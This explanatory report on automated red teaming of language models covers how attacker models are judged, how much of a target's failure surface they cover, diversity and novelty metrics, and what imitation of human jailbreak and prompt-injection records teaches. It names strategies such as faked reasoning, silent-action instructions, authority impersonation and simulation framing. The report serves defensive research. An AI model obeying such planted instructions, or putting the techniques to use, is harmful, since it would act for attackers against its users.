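# How Much of an AI Model's Failures Can Human-Imitating Attackers Find?

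## What is an attacker model, and what would it mean to cover a target's failures?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. With language models, this mostly involves writing inputs that might draw out behavior the developer wants to prevent. The literature focuses mostly on two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. A prompt injection plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else, and the model follows them instead of treating them as data.

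People first looked for models' failures by hand, and they still do. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the usual reasons for automating the search: human testing is slow, and it yields too few attacks, of too few kinds, to train a more robust model. So developers also use attacker models, which are language models that write inputs meant to make another model fail. It is hard to say how many of a model's failures these attackers find without first defining what counts as a failure and what counts as finding one.

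### Attacker, target and judge

An automated test has three roles. The target is the model or AI system under test, the attacker model writes the inputs, and the judge decides whether the target failed. In one round, the attacker model receives a goal, such as making an office assistant forward a private file, and writes an input that might achieve it. The judge then examines the target's response or actions and returns a verdict. In most set-ups, the attacker model receives this verdict before its next try.

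The judge can take very different forms. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the judge can be a language model grading against a written policy, a small classifier that estimates whether personal data got past a detector, or a simple check of whether the target refused. When the attacker's goal is an action, a program can often judge whether the attack succeeded. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, code inspects the simulated environment afterward to see whether the attacker achieved its goal. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) uses one judge to give the attacker feedback and another to score the results, so that an attacker can't raise its final score by exploiting quirks of the judge it practiced on.

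Attacker models differ mainly in where their attacks come from. An imitation-trained attacker learns from recorded attacks, usually by human red teamers, and becomes more likely to write text like theirs. An RL-trained attacker tries out attacks, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. The largest published example is the attacker trained at OpenAI in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026). It earns reward for causing valid failures, while the models it attacks earn reward for resisting and for finishing their original task. A search-based attacker usually leaves the weights alone and improves individual attacks by repeated trial. For example, *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) has a language model write one injection for each technique in a catalog, then rework the ones that fail using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong.

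### The failure surface

Write M for the target, x for an input, M(x) for the target's response, and J for the judge, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure surface is the set

S = { x : J(x, M(x)) = 1 },

that is, all the inputs whose outputs the judge marks as failures.

Language models sample their responses, so the same input can fail once and pass the next time. A more careful definition gives each input a failure probability p(x) and puts x in the failure surface S when p(x) exceeds a stated threshold. The size of S can depend heavily on that threshold. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model with a reputation for caution. They sampled fifty responses to each request at a high temperature, which makes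 sampling more random. The judge marked at least one response as a failure for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% reported by the earlier study, which used one response per request. With a threshold of zero, most of these requests therefore belong to S, even without any attack strategy.

The definition also ties S to the judge, who can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the true criterion it stands in for, and they give the size of the error. If the target truly fails at a rate α, the expected measured rate is

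TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it flags anyway. In their worked example two targets both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors lean in different directions.

### From inputs to failure modes

Nobody can count the inputs in S to work out what share of them the testing hit. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, put the number of possible inputs of just 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at around 10^250, for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A developer wants to know how many separate things are wrong, and a count of inputs would be a poor measure of that even if it were possible. An attack that works will often still work with a different name, a synonym, or an extra sentence at the end. One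 weakness therefore contributes an enormous number of inputs to S, and the weakness that tolerates the most padding would dominate the count.

That calls for grouping failures into failure modes. A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause or a strategy and that the tester counts as one. A strategy is how an attack works, as opposed to its wording or topic. Role-play and false claims of authority are both strategies. Damianakis and Psounis group prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. They collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets, labeled several thousand of them, and sorted the techniques into six classes by what the attack manipulates, such as the apparent source of the text or the reason it gives for complying. Their AutoPI attacker uses a version that splits the six classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

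They also conjecture that successful injections lie in separate regions, one per technique, with gaps between them that small edits rarely cross. They treat this as an intuition behind the design of their attacker and don't claim to have shown it. If it is right, failure modes are properties of the target and the categories only label them; otherwise, the boundaries between modes depend partly on how people choose to classify injections.

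The way failures are grouped changes the measured coverage, sometimes by a lot. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports on an automated attacker for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Within its first 500 successes, the attacker had covered all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies. Of the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy, it had covered somewhat over 95 (about 88%) with attacks that start from the agent's internal state, and somewhat over 65 (about 60%) with attacks that come from outside. A finer grouping would lower these percentages further.

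Groups can also overlap. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) labeled 1,364 attack dialogues by technique, and most needed several labels, so a single success could count toward several strategies. A coverage figure is almost impossible to interpret without the rule used to group the attacks.

### How a high success rate can hide low coverage

Most red-teaming work reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of test goals, that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it is usually the share of goals, and that a goal often counts as met if any one of many attempts met it. A weak attack can therefore score highly through repetition. If it works on each goal once in a hundred tries, 392 tries per goal (the number in one study they re-examined) give a success rate of about 98%, because the chance of at least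 one success is 1 − 0.99^392.

Counting single attacks doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of injection called fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text passes for the target's own reasoning. Attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. An attacker that wrote nothing else would have scored 95% against that model while exposing, on a grouping by strategy, exactly one failure mode. (OpenAI has since trained against these attacks, and they succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.)

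*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for the same system. Its attacker has one component that explores untested parts of an agent and another that follows up on promising leads. Each distinct combination of consequence, injection method and place of injection counts as one vulnerability.

| Version of the attacker | Attack success rate (share of tests) | Distinct vulnerabilities |
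|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploration only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Anyone choosing between the two single-component versions by success rate would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

The missing failures can matter more than their number suggests, since a real adversary needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the testers confined the attacker to one form of structural spoofing, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's formatting, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently missed some of the failures this technique could cause.

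### Six strategies, and three meanings of coverage

Human attackers use some strategies much more than others. Giarrusso and colleagues labeled 1,364 dialogues in which 48 students in a master's course in Rome attacked an Italian language model. The students succeeded in 185 of them. They used role-play or fictional scenarios in 51% of the dialogues, and 15.1% of those succeeded. About 15% of the dialogues used "data poisoning", which here means slipping false premises or gradually escalating material into the conversation, and 17.2% of those succeeded. Ready-made triggers discovered by earlier automated methods had the highest success rate, 23.5%, but the students used them in only 51 dialogues.

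The same unevenness is easier to work through with numbers from an invented target that has six failure modes. Each of six strategies, A to F, exposes one of them. The last column is the product of the two before it, use and success rate, divided by the overall success rate of human attempts, 18.7%.

| Strategy | Share of human attempts | Success rate per attempt | Share of human successes |
|---|---|---|---|
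| A | 50% | 10% | 26.7% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 26.7% |
| C | 15% | 30% | 24.1% |
| D | 8% | 40% | 17.1% |
| E | 1.99% | 50% | 5.3% |
| F | 0.01% | 90% | 0.05% |

This example is simplified so that success rises steadily as use falls. In the Rome data, some of the less common techniques were also among the weakest. The most important row is F, a technique that nearly always works but that people try only once in ten thousand attempts.

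Suppose testing has found A to E and missed F. How much has it covered? Three answers are in use, and they come apart.

Mode coverage is the share of failure modes found, which here is five out of six, or 83%. It counts every mode equally, however rare or harmful. Calculating it requires the total number of modes, which is six here by construction but unknown for any real target. In practice, testers either count against a fixed catalog or estimate what they haven't seen.

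Probability coverage is the share of failure probability that the found modes account for, under a stated distribution of users or attackers. If q is how often that population uses a strategy and s is how often the strategy succeeds, coverage is the sum of q · s over the found modes divided by the same sum over all modes. For the human attackers in the table, coverage is 99.95%. For an adversary who knows all six strategies and uses them equally often, it is 62.5%, because F, the mode that testing missed, then causes 37.5% of failures (0.9 / 2.4). For an adversary who has learned that F works best and uses only F, it is zero. The target and the testing are the same in all three cases, so a coverage figure has to be reported with its distribution.

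Held-out coverage is the share of attacks hidden from the attacker model that use strategies already found. If the hidden attacks are human attempts from the table, the expected coverage is 99.99%. The tester doesn't need a complete list of failure modes, but the measure can miss strategies that the writers of the hidden attacks overlooked. A hidden set of 1,000 human attempts contains no use of F about 90% of the time, and measured coverage is then 100%. Real collections have similar gaps. Damianakis and Psounis note that the benchmarks developers usually use to test agent defenses cover only two to four of their six classes, while people attacking a live defense used several of the neglected techniques far more often.

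Now suppose an attacker model has learned only F. Its attack success rate is 90%, almost five times the human figure. Its mode coverage is one in six, and its probability coverage under the human distribution is 0.05%. On both coverage measures it looks nearly worthless next to the testing that found A to E, even though it found the only failure mode the testing missed.

Such an attacker shows mode collapse, which means that a generator converges on a few kinds of output. Wallace and colleagues often saw this in preliminary runs of their attacker against a single defender. Mode collapse can happen even when the generator's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, stays broad. If the F-only attacker still gave each of A to E a chance of one in a billion, all six strategies would remain in its support, though no practical test would ever show it. Language models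 give some probability to practically any text, unless the sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens, so support alone seldom rules a strategy out. In practice, the number of attempts a strategy takes to appear matters more. Human attackers in the example have F in their support, but on average they need 10,000 attempts to try it once and about 11,100 to see it succeed.

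## How are diversity and novelty of attacks measured?

A few training runs can produce more than a hundred thousand attacks, so researchers rely on numerical scores to detect mode collapse in an attacker model. Some scores compare the attacks' wording, some compare their meaning, and others count the kinds of attack in a set. Different scores can give conflicting results for the same attacks, and a good result on one doesn't rule out mode collapse.

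### Word overlap

A common score is self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each attack x_i in a set X of N attacks, with the other attacks as references, and takes the average:

self-BLEU(X) = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(x_i, X without x_i).

Lower self-BLEU scores mean more varied wording. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − self-BLEU as its main diversity score, to be consistent with earlier work on automated red teaming.

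There are simpler versions. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word runs in a set divided by the total number of two-word runs. A typical n-gram distance between two attacks x and y is

d(x, y) = 1 − |G(x) ∩ G(y)| / |G(x) ∪ G(y)|,

where G(x) is the set of n-grams in x.

All of these measures fail on paraphrases. "Answer as a pirate would" and "Reply in the manner of a buccaneer" ask for the same role-play but share no two-word run, so their two-word distance is 1, the maximum. A hundred paraphrases of one strategy can therefore count as diverse by word overlap while exposing a single failure mode. Something similar happens in real training runs. Tava (2026) found in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that wording stayed varied while the attacks converged in meaning.

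### Distance between embeddings

To compare meaning, researchers use an encoder, a model that turns a text x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. The usual diversity score is the mean distance over all pairs:

D(X) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(φ(x_i), φ(x_j))].

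An encoder should place the pirate and the buccaneer close together. Unfortunately, it also responds strongly to what an attack asks for, and much less to how the attack works. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, generated attacks for 50 harmful goals with known strategies and compared them in pairs:

| Pair of attacks | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same goal, same strategy | 0.72 |
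| Same goal, different strategy | 0.65 |
| Different goal, same strategy | 0.35 |

Changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07, and changing the goal lowered it by 0.37. With a different encoder, a different list of strategies, or both, the drops were 0.09 to 0.13 for strategy and 0.28 to 0.31 for goal.

This can make a collapsed attacker look healthy. One attacker that Song and colleagues tested, ADV-LLM, had a mean distance of 0.305 over attacks on a standard list of goals, not far below the 0.372 of their own diversity-trained attacker. After they removed the information about the goal from the embeddings, ADV-LLM's score fell to 0.004 and their own attacker's only to 0.363. Almost all of ADV-LLM's apparent diversity had come from the list of goals that the testers gave it. (On a second list it kept somewhat more, 0.089.)

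One remedy is to compare only attacks that share a goal. The other is to remove the goal's influence from the measurement, as Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They embedded the goals, found the directions these embeddings span, and removed those directions from each attack's embedding. The remainder is meant to reflect style and tactics. They trained one attacker to differ from its earlier attempts overall and another to differ from them in style. The two had nearly the same overall diversity, 0.15 and 0.14, but style diversity was 0.38 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

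Even among attacks on the same goal, embedding distance can grow without any new strategy. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained an attacker with a bonus for keeping its word choices random. Compared with an attacker trained without the bonus, it had a lower self-BLEU (0.30 versus 0.42) and a higher mean embedding distance among attacks on the same goal (0.34 versus 0.30), both of which indicate more diversity. When the researchers read the attacks, they found more varied settings, with documentaries and training courses alongside the crime novels, but the attacker still wrapped every request in a fictional or professional scenario. They concluded that it had gained no real diversity of strategy.

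That conclusion depends on how one groups strategies. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) lists seven strategy families, separating fiction and hypotheticals from harmless-looking backstories. Under that grouping, the bonus would probably count as having added a strategy.

### Entropy and the effective number of strategies

If strategies are what matter, the direct approach is to label each attack and look at the shares. With p_k as the share of attacks that use strategy k, the entropy is

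H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

It is zero when all attacks use one strategy and largest when they use all strategies equally. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to read: it is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same entropy. Suppose an attacker uses four strategies with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 · (0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94,

and e^0.94 is about 2.6. The attacker has four strategies but is only as diverse as one that uses 2.6 of them equally.

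The labels can also describe harms. Beutel and colleagues saw attacks that aimed at different kinds of harm but all followed one template. Such a set has high entropy over harms but zero entropy over strategies.

Entropy gives rare strategies very little weight. The human attackers in the earlier six-strategy example have an effective number of 3.52. If they had replaced their few uses of F, which nearly always works, with E, the effective number would still be 3.52. So even a perfect measurement of diversity wouldn't show whether testing had reached the rare failure that matters most.

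### The Vendi score

The Vendi score gives an effective number without needing labels. Friedman and Dieng (2022), who introduced it in *The Vendi Score*, start from a similarity function k that equals 1 for any item compared with itself. For n attacks, the similarities form an n × n matrix K. If λ_1, …, λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

The eigenvalues sum to one and serve as the shares p_k. The similarity function must never yield negative eigenvalues, a condition that cosine similarity meets. The score is n if all n attacks are completely different and 1 if they are all identical.

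Suppose four attacks form two pairs of identical attacks, and the pairs have nothing in common. K then consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each block has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the eigenvalues of K/n, with n = 4, are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, which gives a Vendi score of 2. If the attacks within each pair are 90% similar instead of identical, the score rises to about 2.4.

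Mean pairwise distance becomes less sensitive to added strategies as their number grows. For a large set of attacks split evenly among m completely different strategies, it is about 1 − 1/m. Doubling the number of strategies from ten to twenty therefore raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Vendi score doubles. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. Hill numbers differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds.

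Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets they could already rank by diversity. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, and graph entropy did best overall. However, their natural texts were Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic, and a red team usually wants to filter out topic.

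Red-teaming research seems to have hardly used the Vendi score so far, and the score wouldn't solve the problem of goals and strategies, because it depends entirely on the similarity function. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.72 between attacks with the same goal and strategy, and 0.65 between attacks with the same goal but different strategies. If every pair in a set of a hundred attacks had a similarity of 0.72, the Vendi score would be 6.4. At 0.65, it would be only 9.4, although the number of strategies would have gone from one to a hundred.

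### Length, encoders, sample size and labeling errors

Longer attacks tend to look more alike. Before any training, the mean distance between Tava's attacks was 0.24 to 0.26 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 among the longest third. Attacks often grow longer during training, so part of a fall in measured diversity may only reflect length. Tava compared pairs of similar length and found that length accounted for some of the decline but not most of it. At the end of training, the attackers retained 68–72% of their original diversity with this adjustment and 61–63% without it.

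Padding can also make attacks look more diverse. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a penalty for length. The effect of padding presumably depends on whether the extra words are random or elaborate on a framing that the attacks share.

Diversity scores also depend on the encoder. Su and colleagues found that with one encoder, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of categories and how evenly items were spread across them. With a second encoder it was reasonable at both, and with a third it was good only at detecting evenness. Scores from different encoders therefore aren't comparable, and an encoder that separates topics well may still separate strategies poorly.

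Sample size affects some measures more than others. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a study of scam emails aimed at AI email agents, warns that self-BLEU and distinct-2 both change with the size of the set. In a larger set, each attack has more texts to overlap with, and new text increasingly repeats old word pairs. Mean pairwise distance doesn't systematically rise or fall with set size, although it is noisy in small sets. The number of distinct strategies grows with the number of attacks, so Song and colleagues use rarefaction, a method from ecology. They shuffle each attacker's successful attacks 80 times and plot the average number of distinct strategies among the first x attacks, which lets them compare attackers at the same x.

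Labeling errors can make attacks look more diverse than they are. Suppose every attack in a set uses the same strategy, and an automatic labeler gets 10% of them wrong, spreading its errors evenly over three other labels. The measured effective number of strategies would then be 1.5 instead of 1. Errors can also hide diversity, for example when two strategies share a label. Tava's method assigns each successful attack to whichever of seven short descriptions has the closest embedding, and gives it only one label even if it combines techniques. No human audited the labels. No successful attack was labeled "other", either because the attacker invented nothing outside the seven families or because the method assigned its new strategies to those families.

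Errors may not change a ranking if they are equally common in each set being compared. Su and colleagues checked 750 of their own sentences and found that 17.9% didn't fit their topic label, but the rate was similar at every level of diversity, so they expect the ranking to hold. Error rates may differ between two attackers with different styles, so a sample from each would be worth checking by hand.

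### All attacks or only the successful ones?

An attacker can easily produce diverse attacks if they don't have to work, so measuring diversity alone across all attacks can rank a nearly useless attacker first. In Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, the most diverse attacker was a model that had been given only an example in its prompt, with no training to attack, and its attacks succeeded 1% of the time. The attacker trained only for success reached 96%, with almost no diversity.

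Measuring diversity among successful attacks avoids this. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups the successes from 1,024 attacks into clusters, using a similarity threshold of 0.7, and counts the clusters. The count depends on the threshold. In Song and colleagues' data, attacks with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of about 0.7, so with their encoders this threshold would split many attacks that belong together.

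Successful attacks are usually less diverse than the full set of attempts. In records from three training runs, Tava compared successful attacks with all valid attacks on the same goals after each of 72 updates, and the successful ones were more alike every time. The 72 comparisons aren't independent, since each update builds on the last. Reporting diversity for both groups helps explain why the successes are narrow. If the attempts are diverse but the successes are narrow, the target probably resists most of what the attacker tried. If both are narrow, the attacker has tried few kinds of attack, and we can learn little from the result about the target's other weaknesses.

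However, the judge's mistakes can distort measures of diversity among successful attacks. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, measured this diversity with automatic detectors for some of their goals. When they inspected attacks marked as failing to produce malicious code, they found many responses that did contain code, some of it in languages the detector didn't recognize. In other cases, the detector counted code as a success although the target had refused the actual request. Such errors can remove a whole strategy from the successes or add one that doesn't work.

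### Novelty

Diversity is a property of one set of attacks. Novelty compares an attack with a reference body R of earlier attacks, for example by its distance from the closest one:

novelty(x, R) = 1 − max_{r in R} sim(x, r).

A set of attacks can be novel without being diverse, such as a hundred copies of one new attack, or diverse without being novel, such as a copy of a public catalog of jailbreaks.

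Researchers measure novelty against very different sets of attacks. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares each new success with a growing pool of the attacker's own earlier successes, which discourages repetition but can't show whether anyone else knew the attack. Padmakumar and colleagues tried rewarding distance from a fixed set of attacks by an untrained model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader set that includes the starting examples, patterns from public benchmarks and known families of attack.

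Attacks easily score as novel when they are compared with a narrow reference set. *VERA-V* (2025) compares its attacks with the instructions given to the attacker model, finds a word overlap of about 0.0001, and concludes that the attacks are novel strategies. The low overlap shows that the attacker isn't copying its instructions, but it can't show that the strategies are new, because the reference set contains no earlier attacks and word overlap misses paraphrases.

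The result also depends on whether a method takes the closest match or, as some do, averages the similarity over the whole reference body. An attack that exactly copies one of 1,000 earlier attacks and lies at a distance of 0.7 from all the others has an average distance of 0.699, but its distance from the closest one is zero.

With the closest-match formula, adding attacks to R can lower a novelty score but never raise it. A measured score is therefore an upper limit on how new an attack is compared with everything people have tried, including unpublished attacks, and it may be far above the true value. The usual benchmarks for agent defenses leave out whole classes of injection, so an attacker compared with them could score as novel for using techniques that human attackers already know well.

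## What does an attacker learn from imitating human red teamers?

An attacker trained by imitation learns to attack the way the people whose attacks it trains on did, so what it learns depends a lot on who those people were and what they stood to gain. If they seldom tried a strategy, because the rules didn't reward it or because few of them had heard of it, the attacker will seldom try it either.

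### The public records of human attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large collection of 38,961 attacks, which 324 crowdworkers in the United States wrote by chatting with Anthropic's models. Nearly all the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five completed conversations, whether or not the attacks worked.

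Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used a more expert group of red teamers, most of whom had tested several leading models before release. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per harmful goal. The researchers published 537 successful conversations and left out the failed attempts, along with many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

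The later records are much larger and come from games and competitions, in which people mostly attacked AI agents. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) reports on a game with four levels of difficulty, in which players had to score above 75 to reach the next level. A month-long competition in spring 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew about 1.8 million attempts and paid out $171,800 for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. Its host, the security company Gray Swan AI, then ran a second competition with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed the results. Participants there wrote prompt injections, and in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no hint of it. (Wallace and colleagues later reused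 these scenarios to compare GPT-Red with the human attackers, and GPT-Red did better on average.)

| Record | People | Attacks | Successes | What people worked toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | about 35%, by the attackers' own rating | Completed conversations |
| Li and colleagues | at least 6 per target | 537 conversations | all | One success within 30 minutes |
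| *Breaking Agent Backbones* | 13,920 player sessions | 194,331 | 10,935 | The next level |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1,800,000 | over 62,000 | Many, fast and first successes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | Successes that the user wouldn't notice |

The success figures aren't comparable, because the targets, the judges and the definition of an attempt all differ. Even within one record, people can disagree about which attempts succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues had other people re-rate a sample of the conversations, agreement was poor to fair.

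Organizers also hold back the best attacks. The public data from *Breaking Agent Backbones* leaves out the strongest ones, which are far more effective than those released. The 95 attacks that the public can download from the second Gray Swan competition all worked on Qwen, an open model, and failed on every closed model tested. There are good reasons to withhold the strongest attacks, but anyone outside the large laboratories who trains an imitator must use the weaker ones.

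### How the record gets skewed

A few people write most of the attacks. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 red teamers produced roughly 80% of the data. In the second Gray Swan competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. An attacker trained on either dataset would mostly imitate about 50 people.

A single person can also be the only source of a strong attack. Among the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. For four of these, every recorded attack came from one participant. The most versatile template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If the participant who used it had not entered, the record might not contain it.

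What people are paid for also affects what they write. Ganguli and colleagues noticed workers reusing a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, which let them finish many conversations quickly. The organizers of the first Gray Swan competition hoped that several leaderboards would encourage varied strategies. Prizes for first successes may have encouraged variety, but prizes for speed and number favor repeating whatever works. The data does contain groups of nearly identical attacks used for many different goals.

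Shared information also makes people more alike. Nine participants arrived at the fifth of Dziemian and colleagues' templates, possibly because they all knew the same published techniques. Records also lack strategies that weren't widely known when the data was collected. Anthropic's staff found that role-play attacks worked on their models, but the crowdworkers' 2022 data contained none. An attacker that imitated only that data would have had no example of role-play, the strategy that the students in Rome later used most. The data also contains no attempts to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. The instructions didn't suggest such attacks, and the workers apparently didn't think of them.

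The second Gray Swan competition provides the most detailed data on how often attackers used each strategy. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to find and label 27 strategies. The average attempt has about four labels, so the shares below overlap.

| Strategy | Share of attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a valid reason for the action | 51% | 3.5% |
| Telling the agent to act silently | 44% | 3.0% |
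| Posing as an authority or the user | 41% | 3.4% |
| Faking the agent's own reasoning | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Presenting the task as a simulation or fiction | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Switching languages | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Appealing to emotions | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The second row probably reflects the competition's rules. Participants had to keep the user from noticing, so they told the agent to keep quiet. An attacker trained on this record would do the same even in tests where concealment doesn't matter.

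If each label counts as one use, the effective number of strategies is about 18 out of 27. That is fairly diverse, but the three rarest strategies together make up less than half a percent of the labels. A strategy's popularity is also a poor measure of its strength, since the most successful strategy appears in only one attempt in twenty.

The rarest strategies here were also the least successful, unlike strategy F in the earlier six-strategy example, but this doesn't show that they are weak. Only 1,550 attempts used other languages, and their low success rate may reflect who made them more than how well the targets resist such attacks. The older records are no better for judging this, because Li and colleagues' red teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, and Anthropic's workers all lived in the United States.

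Red teamers' expertise limits the record in a similar way. Li and colleagues asked their red teamers to extract biological knowledge from a model that had been through "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove it. Half an hour was too short for people without a background in the field, so the researchers dropped the time limit and let the red teamers choose which questions to work on. Any record written by generalists is likely to contain few failures that only a biologist would recognize.

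### What the training objective asks for

Write h(x) for the probability that an attempt by the recorded population is the attack x, and p_θ(x) for the probability that the attacker model writes x, where θ stands for the model's weights. If attackers work toward given goals, both probabilities depend on the goal. A language model writes one token at a time, so

ln p_θ(x) = Σ_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

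Training looks for the weights that make the n recorded attacks as likely as possible, which means maximizing

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ_i ln p_θ(x_i).

With enough records, this average approaches its expected value under h, which splits into two parts:

E_h[ln p_θ(x)] = −H(h) − KL(h ‖ p_θ),

where KL(h ‖ p_θ) = Σ_x h(x) · ln [h(x) / p_θ(x)].

H(h) is the entropy of the human attacks, which training can't change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The model that scores best therefore reproduces the human distribution exactly, including all of the attackers' habits.

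To see what this means for strategies, suppose that each attack uses just one. Let q_k be the share of human attacks that use strategy k and r_k the model's share. The divergence then separates into a cost for getting the mix of strategies wrong and a cost for getting the wording within each strategy wrong:

KL(h ‖ p_θ) = Σ_k q_k · ln(q_k / r_k) + Σ_k q_k · KL(h_k ‖ p_k),

where h_k and p_k are the distributions of human and model attacks within strategy k. Both costs carry the weight q_k, so a mistake costs more the more often people use the strategy.

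In the six-strategy example, half of all human attempts use A, and one in 10,000 uses F. If a model copies the human mix but cuts A's probability to one in a billion and raises the other five in proportion, its divergence is about 9.7. If it cuts F to one in a billion instead, its divergence is about 0.001. The divergence is roughly 9,000 times larger when A is the strategy cut, although F is the one that nearly always works.

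The wording term causes a further problem. Training puts almost no pressure on the model to write F well, so even if it tries F as often as people do, its versions may succeed far less than 90% of the time. If the record contains no use of F, nothing in L(θ) favors F. Training then lowers F's probability slightly, because any probability the model gives to F is taken from attacks that are in the record. Whatever probability F keeps comes from the model's earlier training on general text.

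These formulas include neither the target M nor the judge J. The objective therefore gives a failed attack the same weight as a successful one, and around 97% of the attempts in the second Gray Swan competition failed.

An obvious fix is to train the imitator only on successful attacks, as Li and colleagues' record allows. The target and judge then influence what it learns, but only through the tests that people ran when the record was made. In the six-strategy example, this raises the imitator's attack success rate (as a share of attacks) from 18.7% to 24.8% and makes F almost five times as common, since F succeeds so often. In the competition data, it would instead make appeals to emotion, which are in the tail, even rarer, because they succeeded about half as often as the average attempt.

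Successful attacks are also concentrated on weaker targets. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks for a benchmark, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Only 44 of them come from Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus. An imitator trained on the whole set would mostly learn attacks suited to weak targets, and the training objective would not reveal this problem.

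### How often would a perfect imitator find a rare failure?

Suppose training works perfectly and the attacker copies the human mix of strategies and their success rates exactly. If it uses a strategy with probability q and the strategy succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attacks is

1 − (1 − q · s)^n.

For strategies E and F, this gives:

| Attacks generated | At least one success with E | At least one success with F |
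|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 59% |

The tester would need about 33,000 attacks to have a 95% chance of seeing F succeed. That isn't necessarily a lot for a machine, and the imitator's main advantage over the people it copies is that it can make far more attempts. It finds nothing that they wouldn't find with the same number of attempts. An attacker that used all six strategies equally often would have a 99% chance of succeeding with F after only 30 attacks.

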